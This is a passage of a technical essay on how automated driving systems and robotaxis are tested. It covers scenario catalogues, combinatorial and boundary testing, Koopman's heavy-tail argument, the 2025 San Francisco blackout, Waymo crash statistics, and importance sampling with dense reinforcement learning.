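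These collections are incomplete. When the DGITM invited specialists to a seminar on 5 September 2024 to think up functional scenarios, they came up with some that the existing lists lacked. They did this in one day, which is a good argument for holding such seminars but also suggests that more scenarios were still missing. The DGITM warns against treating a pass on a regulator's list as proof of safety, since the regulator would then be responsible for having chosen the right scenarios.

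### Foreseeable and preventable

No car can avoid every collision, so testers need a rule for which collisions count as failures. Under ISO 34502, engineers look for *reasonably foreseeable* risk factors. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* states that, in the resulting scenarios, a vehicle should avoid collisions or minimise the accidents it cannot avoid. To apply this rule, testers must decide which situations are foreseeable and which collisions are preventable.

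*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" in terms that can be calculated. A scenario is reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of meeting it in real life is above a chosen threshold. A collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid it, a standard taken from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The method fits a probability distribution to the scenario's parameters, draws many concrete scenarios from it, and simulates such a driver's response to each to find how often the driver avoids a collision. Alternatively, testers can find the range of parameter values in which the driver has a good enough chance of avoiding one.

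In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another vehicle moves into its lane at a steady 15 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. The skilled driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, during which the gap shrinks by 12 m, and then brakes at 7.5 m/s². The gap shrinks by another 10²/(2 × 7.5), or about 7 m, before the car slows to the other vehicle's speed. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap is more than about 19 m. An automated driving system (ADS) fails the test if it hits a vehicle that cuts in 25 m ahead, but a collision with one that cuts in 15 m ahead counts as unpreventable.

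The result depends heavily on how quickly the imagined driver reacts. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, the dividing line moves from 19 m to 27 m, and the 25 m collision also counts as one the driver could not have avoided. A human benchmark can also be too lenient, because an ADS that reacts in half a second needs a gap of only 12 m and could avoid some collisions that the imagined driver could not.

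The threshold for "foreseeable" has a similar weakness, because an event that most drivers never see may happen to a large fleet every month. A United Nations working group seems to have wanted a broader scenario catalogue, since DGITM (2022) reports that the catalogue should not be limited to foreseeable and avoidable cases.

### Testing at the limits

Boundary-value testing concentrates on the ends of each parameter's range. In a common version, the tester tries five values of one parameter (the lowest, one just above it, a middle value, one just below the highest, and the highest) while keeping the others at ordinary values. The middle test is the same for every parameter, so five parameters need 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 tests. This covers single extremes with few tests, but not combinations of extremes.

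Testers can also look for the boundary between success and failure, for example by reducing the gap in the cut-in scenario until the car collides. Under the DGITM's related idea of a "severity envelope", a manufacturer that can show the car responds safely to the most severe scenarios in a family need not test all the milder ones. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that stops for a pedestrian in poor visibility should also stop at 30 km/h on a clear day.

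This logic works only if the tester knows which direction is more severe, and sometimes the most dangerous value is in the middle. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has failed to notice a pedestrian and will reach their crossing point in 3 seconds. The car takes half a second to pass that point. The pedestrian starts 4 m from the car's path, which is 2 m wide.

- **At 1 m/s,** the pedestrian reaches the path after 4 seconds, when the car has gone.
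- **At 2.5 m/s,** the pedestrian has crossed it after 2.4 seconds, before the car arrives.
- **At 1.5 m/s,** the pedestrian is in the path from 2.7 to 4 seconds, and the car hits them.

A tester who tried only the slowest and fastest pedestrians would see no collision. Machine learning can add other gaps inside the range. For example, a model trained on dry and wet roads may misjudge a damp one. Under the DGITM, the manufacturer is responsible for justifying its envelope, and testers can pick concrete scenarios at random from inside it.

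### Testing combinations

Combinatorial testing covers small combinations of conditions, such as pairs, without running every full combination. Three conditions that are each either absent (0) or present (1) have eight combinations, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair. For any two of the conditions, each possible setting (00, 01, 10 and 11) appears in one of the tests.

The omitted tests may include one that would reveal a dangerous combination of conditions. In the earlier example of a car that meets a pedestrian at 36 km/h, that combination is ice, a low sun and a full neighbouring lane.

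| Test | Ice | Low sun | Full lane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | No | No | No | Stops |
| 011 | No | Yes | Yes | Stops |
| 101 | Yes | No | Yes | Stops |
| 110 | Yes | Yes | No | Steers around |
| 111 (not run) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hits the pedestrian |

The car passes every test in the set and still fails when all three conditions are present. The tester could instead run 111, 100, 010 and 001, which also cover every pair and would reveal the failure. But that set omits every case with exactly two conditions present, so it would miss a failure that needs ice and low sun with an empty lane. Testing every combination of the three conditions takes all eight tests.

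Testing only pairs or triples reduces the number of tests more when there are more conditions. Ten two-valued conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair and twelve cover every triple. The number of tests depends more on how many values each condition has. If each has v values, covering all pairs takes at least v² tests and covering all triples at least v³. For Shekar and Arab's five parameters, those with the most values set the minimum, which is 72 tests (9 × 8) for pairs and 504 (9 × 8 × 7) for triples, compared with 15,120 for every combination.

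Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. ISO 21448's bibliography includes a report on combinatorial testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's studies of conventional software, such as medical devices and a web browser, found that one or two factors triggered most failures and that none needed more than six. This is encouraging, but a camera-based system has far more inputs than a browser has settings, and it is less clear what counts as one factor.

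There is little evidence from roads. Waymo's recall over the San Antonio flood described two factors, standing water and a higher-speed road. A test of all pairs would have included this combination if both factors had been on the list. The German accident analysis counted the factors present but did not establish how many were necessary for an accident to happen.

### Language models as scenario writers

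Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models. Hodge and colleagues' October 2026 framework runs on a laptop. One model receives a description of the environment, the system and its safety requirements, and writes scenarios as structured text. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. Each scenario then runs in a simulator. The framework generates similar scenarios if the system under test does badly, and different ones if it does well.

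The researchers tested a simulated robot, not a car. Over 15 million practice scenarios, it had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The researchers compared 512 scenarios from the language models with two sets of 512 random ones, running each scenario 50 times. The robot completed the task in about 82% of runs in one random set and 80% in the other, which had at least five obstacles per layout. It succeeded less often in the language models' scenarios and hit more obstacles. In one layout with a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 runs.

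This find is useful because the written description identifies a likely triggering condition that engineers can investigate. The comparison with random testing is less convincing. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, so the robot may have done worse because its task was longer and the room more crowded. A fairer comparison would have used random layouts with the same numbers of obstacles and tiles. The instructions also suggested complex obstacle patterns and walls, which gave the models some help in finding them. The models covered less of the room than random placement did and sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods. They have not yet tried moving obstacles, which any test of a car in traffic would need.

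Shekar and Arab begin with a hazard analysis. Their language model turns written descriptions of hazards into code for CARLA, a driving simulator. In a sample of 200 scenarios, 94.2% of the code was free of syntax errors and 91.5% matched the description. They report that their method produced 1,000 scenarios in 2.3 hours, compared with 45 hours by hand and 8.5 hours with fixed templates. It also found 23 distinct edge cases, compared with 8 by hand and 12 with templates. In 1,024 runs, CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is much simpler than a commercial automated driving system, had 127 collisions. The collision rate was 17.4% in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists and 7.4% in those with other vehicles.

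The speed is plausible, but the safety results need caution. One entry in the results records a collision even though the car never came within 30 m of the obstacle. Shekar and Arab also report 100% coverage, meaning that every value of every parameter appeared in at least one run, which nine tests could achieve. Their 1,024 runs covered at most 7% of the 15,120 combinations, although they say they tested 87% of those they had identified as critical.

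### What nobody thought of

The main objection to this approach is that a list cannot contain edge cases nobody thought of. Koopman and Widen (2024) raise this objection against ISO 21448 in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They accept that the standard allows for repeated improvement as new hazards emerge, but they object that it still presumes developers can find and deal with enough hazards before release to remove unreasonable risk. This may be impossible if there are very many hazards that each occur very rarely.

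Some failures cited as unforeseeable could have been foreseen. One robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle, because it was tracking the front half and ignoring the rear. Articulated buses are common in city traffic, so a competent list of vehicle types would include them, and proper testing against that list might have prevented the crash.

Defenders of the standards can also reply that ISO 21448 has a clause on evaluating unknown scenarios, and that the 2022 edition added one on monitoring cars after release. Under ISO 34502, developers vary the details of known hazardous scenarios to discover new ones, and the standard includes guidance on constrained random testing. The European regulation requires incident reports and monitoring in service, partly to collect new scenarios.

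This answers part of the objection. A developer who had a scenario with a tow truck and varied the angle of the towed vehicle could have found the Phoenix problem in a simulator. But varying a scenario's parameters cannot add one that is missing from its description, such as whether a person is holding the stop sign. A developer might find the missing parameter through a seminar or a language model, but neither would ensure that nothing else is missing.

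Monitoring can find such cases, but only once the car is among the public, and the list was supposed to find them before then. UL 4600, a safety standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, is more explicit about this limit. Koopman and Widen say it allows for substantial uncertainty at first release and requires developers to track safety indicators and use what they learn on the road to improve the design. They do not propose abandoning hazard analysis, but they disagree with ISO 21448 about how much a developer can know at release. That depends on how quickly new hazards stop turning up as a fleet drives further.

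## The view that surprises never run out

Philip Koopman doubts that new hazards will stop turning up soon enough. Developers find the common kinds of dangerous situation early, but he thinks a huge number of other kinds remain, each so rare that a test fleet will probably never encounter it, but together common enough to matter. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If road hazards are distributed this way, a developer could fix every problem its cars encounter and still hardly reduce the risk.

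### One failure rate, two futures

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developer test-drives it for a billion miles and fixes whatever goes wrong.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise and the car meets each one, on average, once every 100 million miles. During the test, it meets each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the developer almost certainly sees all 100 and, with luck, fixes them.

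Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds and the car meets each one about once every 100 billion miles. The test again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. Fixing every one removes only about 1% of the kinds, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

If the developer fixes each kind of edge case the first time it appears, the share of the risk left after n miles is e^(−n/m), where m is the average distance between encounters with a given kind. Half the risk is gone when n = 0.69m. A fleet covering five million miles a week would need 14 weeks to halve the risk if there were 100 kinds, and more than 260 years if there were 100,000.

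| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between encounters with one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Driving needed to halve the risk | 69 million miles | 69 billion miles |
| Chance of a repeat in the first 20 surprises, without fixes | 87% | 0.2% |

Real traffic probably contains both common and rare kinds of surprise. Suppose 90% of a car's surprises come from kinds that each appear about once every 100 million miles, and the other 10% from kinds that each appear about once every 100 billion. After a billion miles of testing and fixing, the average distance between surprises has risen from about 1 million miles to about 10.1 million. Another billion miles raises it only to 10.2 million. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. A developer approaching it would have no reason to expect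 much more improvement, despite an excellent record.

Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark beside the heavy tail, and the case for it is still partly theoretical. The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that if a car has 100 subsystems and some failures need six of them to interact, a failure could arise in any of about 1.2 billion sets of six. The essay gives the figure as a trillion because it counts the same six in different orders. One reader replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that cars fail for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

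The worked example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but a fix for a badly towed pickup might also help with a jackknifed trailer. If every fix covered 100 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 1,000, and a billion miles of testing would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. How far fixes generalise therefore matters as much as how many strange situations exist. Koopman agrees, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that generalising from observed cases to classes will help.

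### Looking for repeats

Developers can tell which of Koopman's two futures they face from how often surprises repeat, but not from the initial failure rate, which is the same for both of his imaginary cars. With 100 kinds of surprise and no fixes, the first 20 surprises would probably include two of the same kind, whereas with 100,000 kinds they almost certainly would not. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for codebreaking extends this idea. It estimates the chance that the next surprise will be new by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. After 1,000 surprises, the estimate would be close to zero with 100 kinds and about 99% with 100,000.

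A developer that fixes problems immediately will see few repeats, but it can track how often new surprises appear. After 100 million miles, the car with 100 kinds of surprise would meet a new one every 2.7 million miles, while the other would still meet one about every million miles. *Coverage Driven Metrics* recommends tracking this rate but warns that a stretch without surprises does not mean they have run out. A car that meets one surprise per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without any.

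Any count of surprises also depends on which ones are treated as the same kind. The floods that stopped Waymo's cars in San Antonio and San Francisco are one kind if the category is "flooded road", but two if the category includes the speed limit. Broad categories make the list look nearly complete. New software and new cities also change how often surprises arrive, and outsiders have little data to measure that rate. Waymo, for example, claims confidentiality for its regular reports on cars that stop and cannot proceed without help.

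The best-known recent failures are repeats of known problems rather than new surprises. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026 after construction-zone incidents, and the company made changes and gradually resumed its freeway service from late July. Despite those changes, its cars entered active construction zones again, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). But recalls and news reports are a biased sample, because a failure that happens once and hurts nobody is less likely to prompt either.

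### When every car meets the same surprise

Koopman, Kane and Black point out in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that some surprises affect many cars at once, whereas the calculations so far treat them as arriving one at a time. Their examples include extreme weather, clock changes, Halloween costumes and coordinated attacks on a security flaw. If hundreds of cars meet the same situation in the same hour, a developer can't count on repairing a defect after the first incident, before much harm occurs.

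Shared software makes this worse. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told Yoshida that human drivers react to a strange event in different ways, while cars running the same program tend to react the same way. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 2% chance of getting stuck. If their failures are independent, about 20 will get stuck, and almost never more than 35. If they all share one weakness, there may be a 2% chance that all 1,000 get stuck. The average is 20 either way, but a city can cope with 20 stopped cars much more easily than with 1,000.

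The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was a surprise of this sort. Fortune (2025) reports that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections. The cars usually crossed intersections with dark signals correctly, but some were left waiting because requests to remote assistants had backed up.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars met the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. The 829 cars that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually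 drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

A modest rise in requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer, so they handle 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 25, the queue grows by five every minute, and after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next one will wait ten minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo's filing does not give its staffing that evening.) Each waiting car may also block others, which may then need help too.

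The same surge delayed the people trying to clear the streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record every incident, so the true number was probably higher.

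There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted it.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests for help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation rules dated from the company's early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

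These changes should help in the next power cut. They also remove some human checks, so safety at dark signals now depends more on the car's automated decisions. An earthquake could cut communications as well as power, and the car might then lose access to both a blackout map and a remote assistant. Koopman suggests a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal can reveal mistakes that nobody would think to simulate, such as a wrong telephone number.

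### Recognising the unfamiliar

If developers cannot list every surprise, the car has to detect when it has met one. Koopman once saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it. He might have driven between them, but something about the scene felt risky, so he slowed down. When he looked closer, he realised that the dog was on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash that he could not see. Noticing that something was wrong was enough for him to take the safer action before he understood the scene.

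This is difficult for software. Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases and that the problem is far from solved. One cause is the way many classifiers compute confidence. Suppose a classifier can only label objects as pedestrians, cyclists or road signs. It scores how well each category fits, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. In the usual formula, the percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the top category 98%, and so do scores of −5, −9 and −10, even though these low scores mean that no category fits well. The classifier could therefore label a person in a dinosaur costume as a road sign with 98% confidence.

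Engineers can examine the original scores, or run several models and check whether they disagree. Either method has to balance missed surprises against false alarms. Suppose real surprises occur once per million miles, and a detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm every thousand miles. It would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each surprise it caught. A fleet driving five million miles a week would produce about 30 alarms an hour, which a small team could answer. But people who find nothing wrong more than 99.9% of the time may miss a real surprise.

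### Acting on the first near miss

Koopman also wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an injury or an embarrassing news story. In his 2019 paper with Kane and Black, he had already recommended responding to near misses before a similar event causes a loss. This advice assumes that near misses share causes with serious crashes, which researchers dispute.

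The benefit of prompt fixing also depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Suppose one surprise in 50 injures someone. With 100 kinds of surprise, a developer that waited for an injury before fixing each kind would see about 18 injuries in a billion miles. One that fixed each kind after its first appearance would see about two. With 100,000 kinds, there would be about 20 injuries under either policy, because almost every surprise would be the first of its kind. Prompt fixing is therefore most useful if Koopman's pessimistic case is wrong. If he is right, the car has to get through its first encounter with each kind of surprise safely, which is why he emphasizes detection and human help.

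### Four conditions for remote assistance

Companies often describe remote assistants as advisers. Koopman argues that they are essential to safety, because outside very restricted conditions robotaxis cannot yet operate generally without them. He gives four conditions for the arrangement to work:

1. The car must know when to ask. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, the assistant never hears about it.
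2. The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the call. A live picture may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or that something is under its tyres.
3. The assistant must have enough time and enough control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
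4. The assistant must rarely be wrong, because the car often cannot catch the mistake, as when an assistant in Michigan misread a school bus's signals in Austin. Companies therefore need to train, qualify and monitor the people who do this work.

A car travelling at 65 mph covers nearly 600 m in 20 seconds, so an assistant cannot help it avoid a sudden obstacle. The car has to slow down or stop while it waits, which is usually safe on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a freeway. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars did request help, but the third condition was not met because there were too many requests to answer in time.

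Koopman also asks whether a company can afford enough assistants. A small staff is cheaper on an ordinary day, but an emergency needs many people at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University sees the outage as evidence that operators' use of remote assistance should be regulated. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rulemaking. The company also says that an outside audit found its remote assistance programme consistent with industry best practice.

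### The developers' reply: count the total harm

Developers can accept that unknown situations remain and still argue that safety should be judged by total harm. Waymo argues that its cars regularly face difficult events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because it operates at such a large scale. If the cars could not handle many of these events, their crash rate would not be so far below that of human drivers.

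Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published results.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
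| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from mandatory federal reports, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury figure upwards, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

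For the IIHS comparison in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. So the overall benefit is well supported, but its size in a particular city is less certain.

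The heavy-tail argument could still be right. Koopman's example concerns how quickly fixes reduce risk, while crash comparisons measure how high the risk is now. A robotaxi could keep meeting new surprises at a steady rate and still do less harm than human drivers, who sometimes drink, speed or look at their phones.

### Deaths, new cities and larger fleets

The crash record provides the least evidence about the rare failures that would do the most harm. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three events in 271 million miles. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. A defect that killed someone once every 200 million miles, on average, would have had a one in four chance of causing no deaths in Waymo's 271 million.

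Waymo has tried to fill this gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it avoids the errors that lead human drivers to cause fatal crashes. The simulation cannot reveal deaths that only a machine would cause, because all the crashes it reconstructs were between human drivers.

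The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has limited mileage and where California intervened in November 2026. The five areas it covers get little snow. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless operation in Denver, which has snowy winters, and in Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It also plans to operate in London and Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. In each new place, surprises may again be as frequent as they were elsewhere before the company reduced them.

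Fleets are growing too. Republic World (2025) reported that Waymo's fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles in December 2025, and it had 4,488 by the time of the recall that Rivers reported in November 2026. If the distance driven grew in proportion and the rate of surprises per mile stayed the same, the fleet would meet nearly 80% more surprises each week. Koopman suggests in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that expanding from a hundred robotaxis to a national fleet takes about as much effort as fielding the first hundred. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that expansion would require cars to be "magnitudes safer" than people.

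Developers can reasonably argue that each robotaxi mile that replaces a human-driven one should still reduce injuries from independent crashes. But that argument doesn't cover cases like an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi during a blackout. San Francisco has therefore asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test those plans with the city.

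## The view that failures should be searched for in simulated traffic

A list of scenarios omits the dangers nobody thought of, and a fleet may drive for years before it meets the rarest ones. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University prefer to produce such dangers in a simulator. In their method, simulated road users behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments the software makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. These tests can run day and night without hurting anyone.

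In Koopman's pessimistic example, with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a developer needed 69 billion miles of driving to halve the risk. A simulator that made every kind a thousand times more common would reduce that to 69 million simulated miles, but only if it could produce every kind realistically.

### The curse of rarity

Koopman worries about how many kinds of surprise there are. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is that dangerous events are rare, whether or not their distribution has a heavy tail. These events also arise from a great many variables, including the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone nearby. As a result, most driving data contain almost no information about the events that matter most, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity.

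The rarity of dangerous events makes it hard to train a neural network on them. The training software calculates a small change to the network's internal settings from each example, then applies the average of these changes. Suppose one example in a million involves danger, and each ordinary example pushes a certain setting up or down by one unit at random. The ordinary pushes mostly cancel, but a million of them typically leave a total of about 1,000 units in one direction or the other. The dangerous example adds only one unit in the useful direction, so it has almost no effect on the result.

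Deleting the ordinary examples removes noise from the adjustment and keeps the useful part. Liu and Feng prove in general that if the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, deleting them leaves the expected adjustment unchanged. If critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, the deletion also reduces the variance of the adjustment to at most ρ times its former value. With one critical example in a million, the variance falls at least a millionfold. This second result assumes that critical and ordinary examples contribute adjustments of about the same size, which is roughly true early in training, when the settings are still random.

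The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a car that is ten times safer produces a tenth as many dangerous examples per mile. It also affects perception. According to Liu and Feng, the usual methods for unbalanced data can handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

They suggest three remedies, which developers could combine: training on more data from rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and making dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that cover a car's blind spots. Their own experiments focus on rare-event data.

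### Looking for any crash

Engineers use adversarial search to find out how a car can fail, as opposed to how often it will. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The software controls the surrounding traffic, receives a reward whenever the car under test crashes, and gradually learns which manoeuvres cause crashes. If only crashes earn a reward, it may learn something useless, such as ramming a stationary car.

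Adaptive stress testing discourages this by penalising improbable behaviour, so that the search looks for the most likely route to a crash. The testing software controls disturbances such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's steps, and it loses more points for less likely ones. In a simple version, it loses one point for a disturbance with a probability of one in ten and three points for one with a probability of one in 1,000. A crash that needs ten disturbances of the first kind therefore loses ten points and scores worse than a crash that needs only one of the second kind.

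*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes applying this method to a commercial driving system for lorries. Among the disturbances that led to failures, the sideways ones followed a consistent pattern. When the researchers replayed the main patterns, the system failed again in every scenario they tested. Finding such patterns is useful because a search can return hundreds of crashes, and engineers need to know whether they share a single fault.

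The same researchers generated 300 runs with a second search method, DiFS, and recorded nine collisions and ten near misses. They counted an encounter as a near miss if the time to collision (TTC) fell below 1.5 seconds. TTC is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. The search deliberately made the runs dangerous, so their 3% collision rate does not estimate how often the lorry would crash in real encounters.

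### Estimating how often crashes happen

Importance sampling corrects for this distortion. Let p be the probability of a run in real traffic and q its probability in the more dangerous test traffic. The tester counts each crash as p/q of a crash. If the test makes a certain crash 1,000 times more common than in reality, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a crash. The tester then adds up the weighted crashes and divides by the number of runs to estimate the real crash rate.

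Suppose the true rate is one crash per million runs. In plain simulation, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of crashes observed, so a 10% error requires 100 crashes, or 100 million runs. Now suppose one run in ten ends in a crash in the test traffic, and each crash has a weight of 1/100,000. The weighted average is still one crash per million runs (1/10 × 1/100,000), but about 900 runs give the same 10% error.

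Equal weights are the ideal case. In practice, a run's weight is the product of a ratio for every decision by every simulated vehicle, where the ratio is the decision's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. If a driver would naturally cut in with a probability of one in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in ten, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 1/1,000, and staying in lane multiplies it by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. When the test alters hundreds of decisions, the weights can differ so much that a handful of runs determine the whole estimate. Because of this, older versions of the method could handle only short encounters with a few vehicles.

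The method can also make a car look safer than it is. Suppose half of the crashes come from cut-ins, which the test makes common, and half from a failure that the test leaves at its natural rate of one per two million runs. In 900 runs, the tester would almost certainly not see the second failure. The estimate would be half the true rate, but it would look precise. Importance sampling is reliable in the long run only if every crash that can happen in real traffic can also happen in the test. For a short test to be reliable, the important crashes must also be common enough to show up in it.

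### Dense deep reinforcement learning

In 2021, Feng, Liu and their colleagues showed that they could keep the weights under control by interfering with ordinary traffic only occasionally. They had to write the rules for when to interfere by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed at this because crashes were too rare to learn from, so they first condensed the training data:

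1. They simulated ordinary traffic, using models of human driving based on large recordings of real journeys.
2. Every tenth of a second, they calculated a cautious upper estimate of the chance that the car would crash within about a second. They treated a moment as critical if the other vehicles' next actions could change that chance.
3. They deleted all the other moments. A run with no critical moments disappeared from the training data entirely.
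4. They joined the remaining moments together as if each had followed directly from the one before, so that the outcome of the run counted towards the decisions that had caused it.

In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car and made it brake. This created an opening for a second vehicle, which changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and collided with the car. The 28 time steps in between contained nothing critical. Deleting them puts the cut-in immediately before the lane change in the training data, which makes the connection much easier for the network to learn.

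Feng and colleagues first tested their method on finding crashes. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car being tested. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which made about 1.4 trillion combinations. The method deleted 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the moments from the training data. The network learned to cause crashes from what remained, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

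To estimate crash rates, Feng and colleagues limited the network to setting the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous move. All other vehicles kept driving naturally. The researchers penalised the network for crashes with large weights, because these make the estimate noisy. But a network that also generates its own training runs can avoid the penalty by never producing those crashes. In one experiment, such a network underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this problem by collecting the training runs with a separate fixed rule that gave the dangerous move a 1% chance.

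They then counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain simulation of traffic | With steered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| 25 km on a three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
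| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the 400 m highway, steering the traffic raised the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000, from one in 6.3 million runs to one in 310. The number of runs needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the weights were unequal. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so the method still had room to improve. The network also worked on a second simulated car without retraining, which would help an independent tester who has to examine vehicles from many companies.

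In the track tests, a real Lincoln running an open-source ADS called Autoware drove among simulated vehicles. The reductions there were much larger, but they are not comparable with the others because Feng and colleagues used a simpler model. A realistic one would have required about 10,000 laps, even with steered traffic. The car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so it did not have to recognise them with its cameras or lidar. The track tests therefore show that the method works with a real car's planning and control, but reveal little about its perception.

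### What the method found in Autoware

A larger assessment followed in October 2026. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. They assessed it on 14 driving skills and on whole journeys through steered traffic.

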